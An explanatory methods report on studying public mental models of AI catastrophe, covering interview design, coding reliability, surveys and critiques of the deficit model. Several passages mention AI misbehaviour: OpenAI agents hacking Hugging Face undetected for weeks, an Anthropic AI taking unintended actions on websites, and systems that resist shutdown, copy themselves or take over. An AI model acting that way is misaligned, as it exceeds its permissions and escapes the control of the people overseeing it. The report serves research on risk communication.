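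Interviewees also ask questions. In one of the radon interviews reproduced in *Sample transcripts of mental model interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001), a person asks for information and the interviewer puts off answering. In an interview about AI, the most likely question is whether experts think an AI catastrophe will happen. The interviewer can promise to return to the question at the end, ask for the person's own impression, and then answer as promised.

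After an hour-long interview that covers extinction, interviewers should give people at least a short, balanced account of what specialists think. Interviewers in a study of HIV gave teenagers the number of the National AIDS Hotline afterwards. *Eliciting mental models of science and risk for disaster communication* (Doyle, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) reviews 44 articles on such methods and lists the effect of the process on participants as an ethical concern.

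### One person at a time

Focus groups are cheaper per person than individual interviews, but participants tend to keep quiet about beliefs that the rest of the group doesn't share. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom cite a comparison in which people said systematically different things about the value of natural resources in groups and in individual interviews. In a group discussing AI, someone who fears extinction may not admit it after another participant has joked about killer robots. Researchers also can't count how many participants would have raised a topic on their own. If one of eight people mentions a film, the other seven may discuss it only because they heard it mentioned.

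Interviewers can work in person or by phone. Phone interviewers can reach people far away and read from the script without having to look up, but they can't see when someone is tired or confused. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom think the interviewer's experience may matter more than the choice between the two.

### How many interviews are enough

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise that 10 to 15 interviews are often enough to capture the most common beliefs. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes the evidence from the founders of the mental-models approach, who analysed four sets of interviews about environmental risks. The first ten interviews in each set contained about 80% to 92% of the concepts the researchers identified, and interviews close to the twentieth added few new ones.

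Rare beliefs are easier to miss. If a share p of the population would voice a belief in an interview, and the team picks people at random, the chance of hearing it at least once in n interviews is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that none of the n people voices it.

| Share who would voice the belief | 10 interviews | 15 interviews | 30 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 54% | 79% |
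| 10% | 65% | 79% | 96% |
| 20% | 89% | 96% | 99.9% |

A team needs 59 interviews to have a 95% chance of hearing a belief that 5% of people would voice. Some people who hold a belief won't mention it. If 10% of people hold a belief, the chance of hearing it in 15 interviews is 79% if all of them would mention it, but 54% if only half would. Better prompting can therefore improve the chance of hearing a belief as much as doing more interviews.

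Guest and colleagues object to formulas of this kind because interviewers rarely choose people at random and can't know in advance how common an unknown belief is. They propose checking during the study for saturation, the point at which new interviews add little or nothing. If the first five interviews contain 40 distinct ideas and the next three add two more, the new information is 2/40, or 5%, which just meets the looser of their two thresholds. The stricter one requires no new ideas.

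*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes another rule, in which a team does, for example, ten interviews and then continues until three in a row add nothing new. Both rules can easily miss rare beliefs. A belief that 10% of people would voice has a 73% chance (0.9³) of being absent from any given three interviews.

A study of AI catastrophe probably needs more than 15 interviews. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* concludes that larger samples may be necessary when questions are loosely structured, when researchers develop many codes from the transcripts, and when participants know little about the subject. All three conditions apply here. Thirty interviews, with people ranging from daily users of AI to those who avoid it, would be reasonable.

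### Coding the transcripts

The two coders use the factors in the expert diagram as codes and practise first on interviews from outside the study. For AI, it also helps to record whether the person brought up an idea before or after the interviewer did, and whether they believed it. Someone who says "like in the films, but that's silly" is mentioning a machine takeover only to reject it.

Some remarks will fit no code. Gibson and colleagues asked people in three villages in south-west England about the ground beneath them, and to the researchers' surprise water came up throughout the interviews, often as underground rivers. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise adding codes for such topics, especially when they involve decisions that the experts hadn't considered. A person might say, for example, that she is steering her son away from a career in programming. Her remark needs a code even if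 the diagram covers only voting. (Whether a remark that contradicts the experts is a mistake is a separate question, which the coders don't have to settle.)

Two coders can agree by luck, so researchers correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of interviews on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the code. Here are invented results for the off switch in 30 interviews:

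| | Coder B: mentioned | Coder B: not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: mentioned | 16 | 2 |
| Coder A: not mentioned | 2 | 10 |

The coders agree on 26 of 30 interviews, so Pₒ is 0.867. Each finds the off switch in 18 interviews, or 60%, so by chance they would both say yes 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both say no 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Pₑ is therefore 0.52, and κ = (0.867 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find disagreement more intuitive to think about. These coders disagree 13.3% of the time, which is 0.28 times the 48% expected by chance.

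Kappa is most useful for codes that apply to very few interviews. If two coders read 30 interviews and each finds "dependence on AI" in one, but not the same one, they still agree on 28 of the 30, or 93%. Kappa is −0.03, because they never agreed on who said it. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, one item had 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.027. Reporting only the average percentage agreement could hide this problem in the codes that matter for catastrophe.

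If coders keep confusing the codes "nobody would notice in time" and "the AI would resist", it would be better to rewrite the definitions and code the transcripts again than to merge the two codes, which is the usual remedy. Merging them would make the transcripts useless for studying beliefs about the off switch.

### The confirmatory survey

Interviews show which beliefs exist but give only a rough idea of how common they are. If 3 of 15 interviewees hold a belief, the 95% confidence interval for the population runs from about 4% to 48%, even if the team chose the interviewees at random. If 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen survey respondents hold it, the interval is about 18% to 22%.

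In the HIV study, only a few interviewees had misconceptions about how to use condoms, but the survey showed that these were common, even among people who otherwise knew a lot. Respondents who held them were more likely to have unsafe sex. A survey on AI should likewise ask about decisions, such as whether the respondent supports a pause in AI development, so that the team can see which beliefs go with which choices.

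Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer true/false statements to multiple choice, because multiple-choice options can give the answer away. After each statement, respondents say how sure they are of their answer, from 50% (just guessing) to 100% (certain). If they are 80% sure on average but right only 60% of the time, they are overconfident by 20 points. A message may need to address both wrong beliefs that people hold confidently and correct beliefs that they hold with little confidence. The ratings double the number of questions, so a shorter alternative is to offer "maybe true" and "maybe false" as answers. Either method is better than a "don't know" box, which lets people skip questions on which they have a tentative view.

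The survey statements should use interviewees' own words where possible, but those words can be ambiguous. One respondent may take the statement that AI could "get a mind of its own" to be about consciousness, and another may take it to be about disobedience. When economists replaced "inflation" with "prices in general" in a survey question, some respondents thought of their own shopping, and the answers varied more. To find such problems, researchers ask a few people to read the draft aloud and say what they are thinking as they answer.

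People may also agree with anything that sounds alarming, as many did in surveys on climate change. A balanced set of statements helps to separate knowledge from worry:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds alarming | "AI agents have broken into another company's computers." | "Nearly all AI experts expect AI to cause human extinction." |
| Sounds reassuring | "Some AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI near zero." | "AI can't hurt anyone unless it has a robot body." |

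Someone who is merely worried will tend to mark both alarming statements true and both reassuring ones false, and so get two of the four right. The survey can also include "People could always switch AI off", but the team shouldn't score that statement while specialists disagree about the answer.

Respondents learn from any questionnaire. A person who has never thought about shutdown may read "An AI system might copy itself to avoid being switched off", find it plausible and mark it true. The team would then record a belief that the question created. People who see a false statement repeatedly may later remember it as true, so respondents should get the correct answers before they leave. To limit the effect on the results, the team can put an open question on the first page, prevent people from going back to change their answers, and leave questions about extinction until the end.

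### What is harder about AI

People use "AI" to mean very different things. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) mentions users who may wrongly believe that a coding agent can't read certain private files, and so send sensitive data to another company. Such a user could know a lot about one kind of AI and have no opinion on catastrophe. Another interviewee might be thinking only of a film robot. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports experiments on how people react to AI they see as acting independently or as having feelings. If two interviewees say "it would never hurt us", one may mean that it only follows orders and the other that it would care about people.

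This is why the script includes a question about what people were picturing. The survey has no interviewer to ask this, so each statement has to specify the system, for example "an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself". The description gives respondents a little information, but without it the team couldn't interpret their answers.

Beliefs about AI can also change within months. Interviews in June 2026 would have missed whatever people concluded from the attack on Hugging Face in July. The correct answers change too. "Congress has a bill before it to ban superintelligent AI" was false in August 2026 and true in October, and it will be false again in January if the bill lapses and nobody reintroduces it. The questionnaire behind *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* drew on lay beliefs described in earlier studies, which saves money, but a team that did this for AI might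 be measuring last year's beliefs. It would be safer to finish the interviews within a few weeks, start the survey soon afterwards and date both. Reynolds and colleagues could wait 17 years to repeat the climate questionnaire, but a team working on AI might repeat a fixed core of questions every six months.

The last difficulty is that people may make up reasons on the spot. Mason (2002) describes a view that interviewers construct knowledge with the interviewee more than they uncover it. According to *Children's Mental Models of Prenatal Development*, some researchers argue that open questions generate mental models as well as reveal them. That study was about children, but an adult who is asked how AI could cause extinction, and has never considered it, is in much the same position. Persistent prompting brings out more of what people already think, but it may also push them to invent more.

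To spot answers that people invented during the interview, a team can check whether an idea came up early or only after the fourth "What else?", and call ten interviewees back two weeks later to see whether they give the same explanation. An invented answer still has some value, because readers of a leaflet will also be working out what they think as they read. But the leaflet shouldn't use a paragraph to correct a belief that nobody held until an interviewer asked about it.

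## What interview studies have found when the subject was AI

A search of the web and a preprint archive on 6 December 2026 found no study that applied every step of the mental-models approach to AI catastrophe. The search may have missed one, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, from March 2026, describes research on how audiences judge existential risk from AI as comparatively scarce. Existing studies used only some of the steps, or asked about AI in general or one use of it.

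The FrameWorks Institute ran the most complete of these projects, which covered what it calls the social implications of AI. It interviewed experts and members of the public in 2020, tested messages until 2024, and published its recommendations in 2026.

### Eleven experts and 25 members of the public

For *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI*, the FrameWorks Institute first interviewed 11 researchers and advocates for an hour each. Four were generalists, three specialised in child welfare, two in policing and two in health care. The interviews focused on predictive algorithms, programs that use past data to forecast things such as where crime will happen.

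The researchers used these interviews, the published literature and a feedback session to write a "field story", which took the place of an expert model and is a list of key points rather than a diagram. According to the summary in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021), predictive algorithms often rely on biased data, reflect their designers' values and can make existing injustice worse, and governments do little to oversee them.

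In October 2020 the researchers interviewed 25 Americans over Zoom for about two hours each. They started with open questions about technology, computers and AI, let people steer the conversation, and then asked about two of the three specialist fields. This procedure was close to a mental-models interview, but the researchers analyzed the interviews for cultural models, the assumptions that members of a society share. They generally reported only those they found in a large majority of interviews, so if five of the 25 people had feared extinction, they might not have reported it. Only one of the 25 had no college education, so the interviews also provide little evidence about people without any.

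### What people assumed about AI

Conklin and colleagues found that people used "AI" for almost any impressive new technology. They thought of Alexa and Fitbit watches more readily than of robots taking over, and they overlooked familiar systems such as Google's search engine.

Many interviewees thought of prediction as a kind of seeing. They expected AI to catch criminals and child abusers by watching them, and one person suggested implanting chips in children at risk so that social workers could monitor them all day. When AI did harm, people blamed a glitch or a person with bad intentions. They considered the technology itself objective and assumed that its makers meant well.

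People also saw AI as a replacement for human beings, but how capable they thought it could become depended on what they meant by intelligence. Those who thought of intelligence as stored information expected AI to be better than people, while those who thought of it as creativity and feeling doubted that AI could ever care for a child, an idea one participant found as unrealistic as "a dress made of water".

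Fear of a takeover followed from the idea of replacement. People assumed that AI would keep improving, and reasoned that it must eventually surpass them:

steady progress → AI more capable than people → robots take over

Conklin and colleagues call this science fiction and don't report how people thought the second arrow would work. Some may have imagined robots that want power, and others a society that gradually hands power over. A mental-models interviewer would have asked them how that would come about.

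FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) condenses the assumptions into four: that AI is an innovation that makes life easier, that it is opposed to humans, that it is a consumer product, and that harm comes from "bad actors". The institute treats the last as an obstacle because it distracts people from regulating the industry. A specialist in biological weapons would be less critical of it, because somebody using AI to start a pandemic is one of the main routes to catastrophe, and a person who worries about bad actors already understands part of that risk.

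### The recommended definition and its effects

The institute recommends defining AI as a computer process "used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data" and adding that AI isn't aware or conscious in the way humans are.

A pilot first tested five wordings of a definition on 250 people. Each person rated nine statements about AI, read one of the definitions and rated the same statements again. Understanding improved on average, though only 21% of people said theirs had changed. One statement, that AI is designed to search for patterns in data, was almost exactly what people had just read, so some of the improvement may only reflect short-term memory. Nobody rated the statements twice without reading a definition, so the pilot can't show how much of the change came from answering the same questions again.

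Three online experiments with 7,867 adults followed between July 2022 and March 2023. Including the pilot, six focus groups and two rounds of 50 short interviews, about 8,250 people took part in the message tests. In the experiments, some people read a short text for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, while the control group answered the questions without reading a text.

The methods supplement to the 2026 brief, also by the FrameWorks Institute, reports effects of about 2% to 7%. Two texts about the people who build and run AI reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans, one by about 4% and the other by about 6%. A text that described AI as an "echo" of society's biases increased understanding of the harm by only about 2%, but a version that also mentioned powerful people increased it by 6.5%.

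These effects are small and hard to interpret. The control group read nothing, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the recommended wording from the effect of spending half a minute reading about AI. A second control group that read a different text about AI would have helped. The third experiment also tested 14 texts, and if the institute compared each with the control group on five sets of questions, it made 70 comparisons. Even if none of the texts worked, three or four of those comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The institute also considered some weaker results that passed a 10% threshold, though it says it doesn't usually base recommendations on those.

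The data are also old. The 25 long interviews took place two years before ChatGPT came out, and the last experiment ended before AI agents were widely used. Only the focus groups of August 2023 and the short interviews of August 2024 are more recent.

None of the survey statements mentioned AI taking over. The evidence that the definition calms this fear comes from the focus groups and short interviews. People who had said that AI thinks for itself and might take over were "seemingly reassured" to hear that it has no consciousness. The brief doesn't give the number who changed their minds, and nobody checked whether they still felt reassured a week later. All six texts in the 2024 interviews opened with the definition and went on to subjects such as corporate power or biased data, so something other than the definition may have reassured people.

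### How the choice of experts decided what counted as an error

The FrameWorks Institute praises the definition for correcting the idea that AI is an intelligent being that threatens human existence. The institute argues that once people put that fear aside, they can think about what they can control. This makes sense for a project on biased algorithms, because someone preoccupied with robots may never ask why a police computer keeps sending patrols to her street.

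Suppose a participant starts out thinking that AI could take over and ends up thinking that people can control it. She has given up a misconception according to the tool diagram, in which operators can always shut a system down, but acquired one according to the agent diagram, in which a capable system can resist shutdown. The institute had chosen its 11 experts for their knowledge of predictive algorithms, so its research assumed that fear of a takeover was mistaken without testing whether it was. A panel of specialists in loss of control would probably have listed the same fear among the things people get right, and might have called the definition harmful.

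The institute did not set out to study catastrophe, so it was reasonable to consult experts on its own subject. But another team might borrow the definition because it tested well, and adopt the institute's judgement about takeover without noticing.

Interviewees relaxed when they heard that AI isn't conscious, which suggests that their mental model linked consciousness to takeover. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on consciousness. It requires systems that can plan and understand what power would gain them, whether or not they feel anything. A specialist who thinks a takeover very unlikely could also agree that consciousness matters little, since a program can beat everyone at chess without being aware of the board. The belief that only a conscious machine could escape control is a better candidate for a misconception than the fear of takeover, because both kinds of expert could reject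 it.

### The "misconceptions" in 2026

In its third experiment, the institute used eight statements to measure misconceptions about AI. Several have become harder to score since 2023. The table combines the two statements about consciousness and emotions and leaves out one that nearly repeats the statement about human input.

| Statement | Scored as a misconception if people | As of December 2026 |
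|---|---|---|
| "AI can do everything that humans can do" | Agree | Still false. A system that manages a hard task may fail at a simpler one. |
| "Humans aren't necessary to develop AI" | Agree | Still false, though AI now does part of the research. |
| "AI does not need human input" | Agree | Partly true. A person sets the goal, but an agent can then do a day's skilled work by itself. |
| "Humans are involved in all aspects of AI" | Disagree | Doubtful. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. |
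| "AI can think and reason just like humans can" | Agree | Ambiguous. AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem, but perhaps not in the way a person would. |
| AI can develop a consciousness, or feel emotions as humans do | Agree | Unsettled. Researchers have no agreed test for either. |

A respondent who follows the news could now get a worse score than one who doesn't. If she learns about agents and moves from 2 to 6 on the seven-point scale for "AI does not need human input", her misconception score rises by about 8 points out of 100, assuming the eight statements count equally, even though she has learned something true. Other statements rated in the pilot have lasted better. Any panel of experts would still call it false that AI's results are always accurate or that they are always unbiased.

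The recommended messages have become outdated in the same way. One sample text in the 2026 brief says that people have to interpret AI's results and put them to use in the real world. That is true when a social worker reads a risk score, but not when an AI agent acts on its own results. "Finding patterns in data" is still a fair account of how AI systems learn, but a reader who knew only that would have no reason to expect an AI system to break into another company's computers.

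### Narrower interview studies

For *Reflection of Its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Ideas about ethics and what makes people human were central for both groups. According to a later summary by Brauner and colleagues, both groups also emphasised that AI reflects its creators' values and biases, which the FrameWorks interviewees had mostly missed.

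Public opinion may have changed between the two studies, or the questions may have brought out different beliefs. Jensen and colleagues used a flexible script and skipped questions that people had already answered, while the FrameWorks interviewers spent much of their time on policing, child welfare and health care. How far such results can be compared is still an open question, according to *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, the plan for a workshop in September 2026.

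Mental-models researchers have had more success with particular uses of AI. Ho and Goh (2025), in *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, studied self-driving cars in Singapore. The team's announcement, *New pub on mental models of AI in AVs in TRF*, describes seven focus groups with drivers, non-drivers and developers. Participants of all three kinds saw benefits in transport services that use such cars, but their models of the risks from the technology itself and its effects on society differed notably.

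Because the study included developers, the researchers could compare laypeople's mental models with those of people who build the technology. But they used focus groups, so the study can't show how many people would have raised a risk on their own. Self-driving cars are also a much easier subject than AI catastrophe. Someone deciding whether to ride in one can watch it drive past, and can change her mind after one bad trip.

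For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters from the US National Weather Service. Ann Bostrom, one of the founders of the mental-models approach, worked on the study. The interviews took place between October 2021 and May 2022 and typically lasted about an hour and a half. Each forecaster looked at one of two experimental AI tools, one that predicted severe hail and one that predicted storm type. The forecasters rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, thought aloud while they read six pieces of information about it, and then rated it again.

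Three of the 16 forecasters refused to give a first rating because they knew too little, and the other 13 gave ratings from 2 to 8. Figures on the tool's past accuracy increased trust for 14 of the 16, and information about its developers increased it for 11. Interviewers called the tool AI in some interviews and only "new guidance" in others, but this made no meaningful difference to the ratings. Forecasters checked the output against their own understanding of how storms behave. Several also wanted to use a tool repeatedly before relying on it, and one said he didn't trust black boxes until he had seen them in action.

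A voter thinking about AI catastrophe has no expert knowledge of her own to check a prediction of loss of control against, and nobody can show her how accurate such predictions were in the past. The forecaster study still offers a useful technique. Its interviewers asked participants to recall a recent storm that had been difficult to forecast, and kept returning to it so that participants would describe what they really did. An interviewer on AI could ask about the last time an AI system did something the person hadn't expected.

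### What ratings show

Surveys reach far more people than interviews, and some have compared the public with experts directly. For *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. It found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Both groups wanted more control over AI in their own lives and worried that the government would be too lax.

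The percentages show a large gap in optimism but not the reasons for it. Experts may have been thinking of new medicines and the public of lost jobs. The answers also don't show who fears catastrophe, because someone could expect mostly good effects and still see a 5% chance of extinction.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked about catastrophe. They wrote 71 short scenarios of what AI might do within ten years and showed each participant a random 15. The participants were 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany. Participants rated each scenario on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100. The table gives average ratings for likelihood and for value, meaning how good or bad the scenario would be if it happened.

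| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | −80.8 | −43.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 | −50.8 | −45.8 |
| has its own consciousness | −51.7 | −10.7 | −22.6 | −37.1 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −21.6 | +25.9 | −47.9 | −43.5 |
| knows everything about me | +34.6 | +43.8 | −62.8 | −47.0 |

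The public thought the destruction of humanity much more likely than the experts did. The ratings come from a six-point scale converted to −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100, so they aren't probabilities. The public's average of −19.8 is almost exactly the third point, just on the unlikely side of the middle. One person who ticks that point may have a 40% chance in mind and another 2%. The experts' average is also less reliable than a sample of 119 suggests. If each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, about 25 people rated each one.

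In the value ratings, the public surprisingly rated the destruction of humanity about as negatively as personal loneliness, and less negatively than an AI that knows everything about them. Experts rated the personal risk from an AI that knows everything about them at 74.4, but the risk from one that destroys humanity at only 30.7. They may have rated the second risk lower because they didn't expect it to happen, even though they rated likelihood separately. Or people may have answered quickly, based on how each phrase made them feel. Brauner and colleagues say that their method captures emotional reactions more than careful thought, and that it doesn't reveal the motives behind them. Hoes and Gilardi's participants likewise rated the impact of extinction about the same as that of present harms.

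PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes Brauner and colleagues as mapping mental models. For designing a message, a mental model must include beliefs about what causes what, which a rating of one outcome leaves out. Two people might both rate the destruction of humanity as unlikely, one because she trusts engineers to shut down a dangerous system and the other because he thinks AI will never be clever enough. News that an AI system had resisted shutdown should worry her more than him, but a survey that recorded only their ratings would treat them as the same.

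Average ratings for separate scenarios can't supply the missing causal links either. The German public thought it fairly likely that people would lose control of AI and fairly unlikely that AI would destroy humanity. But most people who rated one of these scenarios never saw the other, and nobody had to say whether the first would lead to the second, so the averages don't show that Germans expect to survive a loss of control.

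Correlations come a little closer. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared how American voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios. Voters who thought misuse likely also tended to think geopolitical dangers likely, and those who thought geopolitical dangers likely tended to expect catastrophe. Experts' ratings had few such links. The voters may have had a causal chain in mind:

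misuse of AI → conflict between countries → catastrophe

The same correlations could also come from people who don't think that one danger causes another. If half the respondents are anxious and rate every danger 5, and the other half are calm and rate every danger 2, the ratings correlate perfectly. Conversely, everyone might believe that misuse could cause a catastrophe and rate misuse 4, but disagree about how well governments would cope. Their ratings of catastrophe would then vary while their ratings of misuse did not, so the two would show no correlation.

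Open-ended survey questions preserve more of people's reasoning. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans, partly because standard survey questions don't easily capture how people see new technologies. A metaphor only hints at someone's reasoning, since a person who calls AI a thief may mean that it steals jobs or that it steals drawings. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked Americans for their fears and sorted the answers into 86 kinds. Some people who feared for jobs explained how the harm would happen. They said companies would prefer AI because it needs no health insurance or time off, so people would lose their jobs, and poverty and social unrest would follow. A researcher could draw that answer as a diagram and compare it with an expert's, arrow by arrow.

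## Judging whether a lay doubt is an error or knowledge

Once a team has coded its interviews, it has to decide which beliefs to correct among those that differ from the expert model. This is hard with doubts about AI catastrophe. One person may doubt the danger because she thinks a computer can only follow instructions, and another because he has heard technology companies exaggerate before. If the team treats both doubts as errors, it will lecture the second person, who has noticed something true, but if it corrects neither, it will leave the first relying on a false belief.

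### The reasons people give

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey from the same year in which Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their responses. The researchers then coded the answers of the 342 who disagreed, some of which contained several reasons.

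| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | An answer of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown." |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon." |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | "It will only do as programed." |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced." |
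| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness." |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | AI would need "a physical presence" |

Few of these people based their doubt on a mistaken belief about how AI works. The answers about control, capability and bodies come from at most 14.4% of the doubters, or 49 people, which is less than 5% of all respondents. A leaflet that corrected all of these beliefs would not address the reasons most doubters gave. More people may hold such beliefs without mentioning them, because respondents wrote only brief comments and nobody asked follow-up questions. The sample also wasn't representative of Americans, and Rethink Priorities warns that people may have made up their reasons after deciding.

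The wording of the statement caused some of the disagreement. Many respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war may still want a law on AI.

Newer polls give little detail on why people doubt. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) asked people to explain their ratings of AI's risks, but only 6% rated the risks as low, too few to analyse. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely and didn't name AI as a top issue.

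These voters may not care, as the title suggests, or they may resemble the householders who thought radon was permanent. A voter who believes that no law could stop AI has little reason to make it a priority, however much she fears it. The poll can't distinguish these explanations, and only the second involves a belief that a message could address.

### Doubts that rest on a false claim

"It will only do as programed" is a factual claim, and it is wrong if it means that AI does only what people intend. Engineers write the code that trains a modern AI system, but the system learns most of its behaviour from data. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI had taken unintended actions on real websites. The claim that AI needs a body to do harm is also wrong, since OpenAI's agents had no bodies when they hacked Hugging Face.

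The case for correcting beliefs like these is strong. Suppose a voter opposes compulsory safety tests because she thinks a program can't do anything its makers didn't intend. She is making a mistake by her own standards, and she would probably want to know. Leaving the belief alone out of respect for her opinion would not help her.

A correction shouldn't go further than the evidence. Someone can accept that AI systems do unintended things and still expect people to contain them, as some specialists do. A leaflet that says "AI sometimes does what nobody intended, so it could kill us all" corrects one belief but also adds a second claim, which needs its own evidence.

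Some doubts were reasonable when people expressed them and have since become wrong. One respondent in 2023 wrote that AI was just taking information and rewriting it. That was a fair description of many people's experience of a chatbot, but it doesn't describe an agent that does a day's skilled work by itself.

Other doubters reasoned that AI isn't dangerous now, so nobody needs to make it a priority now. Their premise may be true, but the conclusion depends on another assumption, such as the belief, which experts dispute, that people will have time to respond once the danger is obvious.

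Experts also leave steps out of their arguments. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% depended on at least one unstated premise. Value judgements were the most likely to go unstated. Researchers working from a recording have to guess the missing premises, which an interviewer could ask about.

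On existential risk, the podcast's optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the danger are at opposite extremes, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests on one podcast may not be typical, but if even these two agree about current AI, teaching lay people about it won't necessarily end their doubts.

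### The critique of the deficit model

In science communication, the "deficit model" is the assumption that people doubt science because they don't know enough about it. If it were right, more information would remove the doubt. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication*, Scheufele says decades of research have thoroughly discredited it. People also judge whether a claim fits their values, and more facts can make them disagree more.

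The mental-models approach is open to the same criticism. Its researchers listen to people first, but then sort what they hear into gaps and misconceptions, which are both deficits. Its defenders can point to radon, where householders lacked a fact that mattered to them, namely that the gas soon leaves a house. But householders had no particular reason to distrust anyone who told them this, whereas much of what people hear about AI comes from companies that sell it.

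### What the sheep farmers knew

The best-known case against the deficit model comes from sheep farming in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, thunderstorms there brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The British government first said there was no risk, then on 20 June imposed a three-week ban on moving sheep in the affected areas or sending them to slaughter.

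*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains why three weeks seemed long enough. Officials had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. Lambs lose about half their caesium every 12 days, so if they took in no more, they would be under the limit in about a week (12 × log₂ 1.5 ≈ 7 days).

But they did take in more. The scientists had relied on studies of lowland clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't absorb it. Hill soil is acid and peaty, and caesium in it stays available to roots:

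caesium in soil → caesium in grass → caesium in lambs

The official model had in effect left out the first arrow. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and it didn't lift the last restrictions until 2012.

*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) describes interviews with the farmers, who knew about sheep but not the chemistry of caesium. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into small plots on the hillside. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. There was so little of this grass that, one farmer said, the flock would have turned it into a desert within days.

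Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site where the authorities had been secretive about a fire in 1957. Scientists answered that the mixture of two forms of caesium matched fresh fallout from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of it came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including the Sellafield fire and nuclear weapons tests. So the farmers were partly right, though some of their evidence was poor. For example, one pointed out that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers met the hills where the readings were highest.

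The farmers were not right about everything. Some accused the scientists of having known all along that the contamination would last, and some thought the scientists were too arrogant to admit their ignorance. Wynne notes that these accusations contradict each other if taken literally, but he treats them as ways the farmers defended their identity as specialists. That may explain the accusations, but a team writing a leaflet still has to ask whether they were true.

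Other scholars thought admirers of such studies went too far. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, the sociologist of science recalls changing the emphasis of his work because some analysts had begun to treat any contribution to a scientific debate as equally valid. In Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, the reviewer of a book that took Wynne's study as a model concludes that the local people it described had great difficulty understanding science. Both objections are compatible with what happened to the bentonite trial. The farmers had spent their lives keeping sheep, so the scientists should have listened to them about fences, but that experience didn't make them authorities on isotopes.

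### What lay people might know about AI

Nobody has the experience with superintelligent AI that those farmers had with sheep, so the case for lay knowledge is weaker here. But some parts of the expert diagram cover things many people see every day. A nurse knows how long her hospital takes to adopt new software and whether it could treat patients if the computers failed. Both facts bear on Kapoor and colleagues' view that organisations and their resilience will limit the harm AI does.

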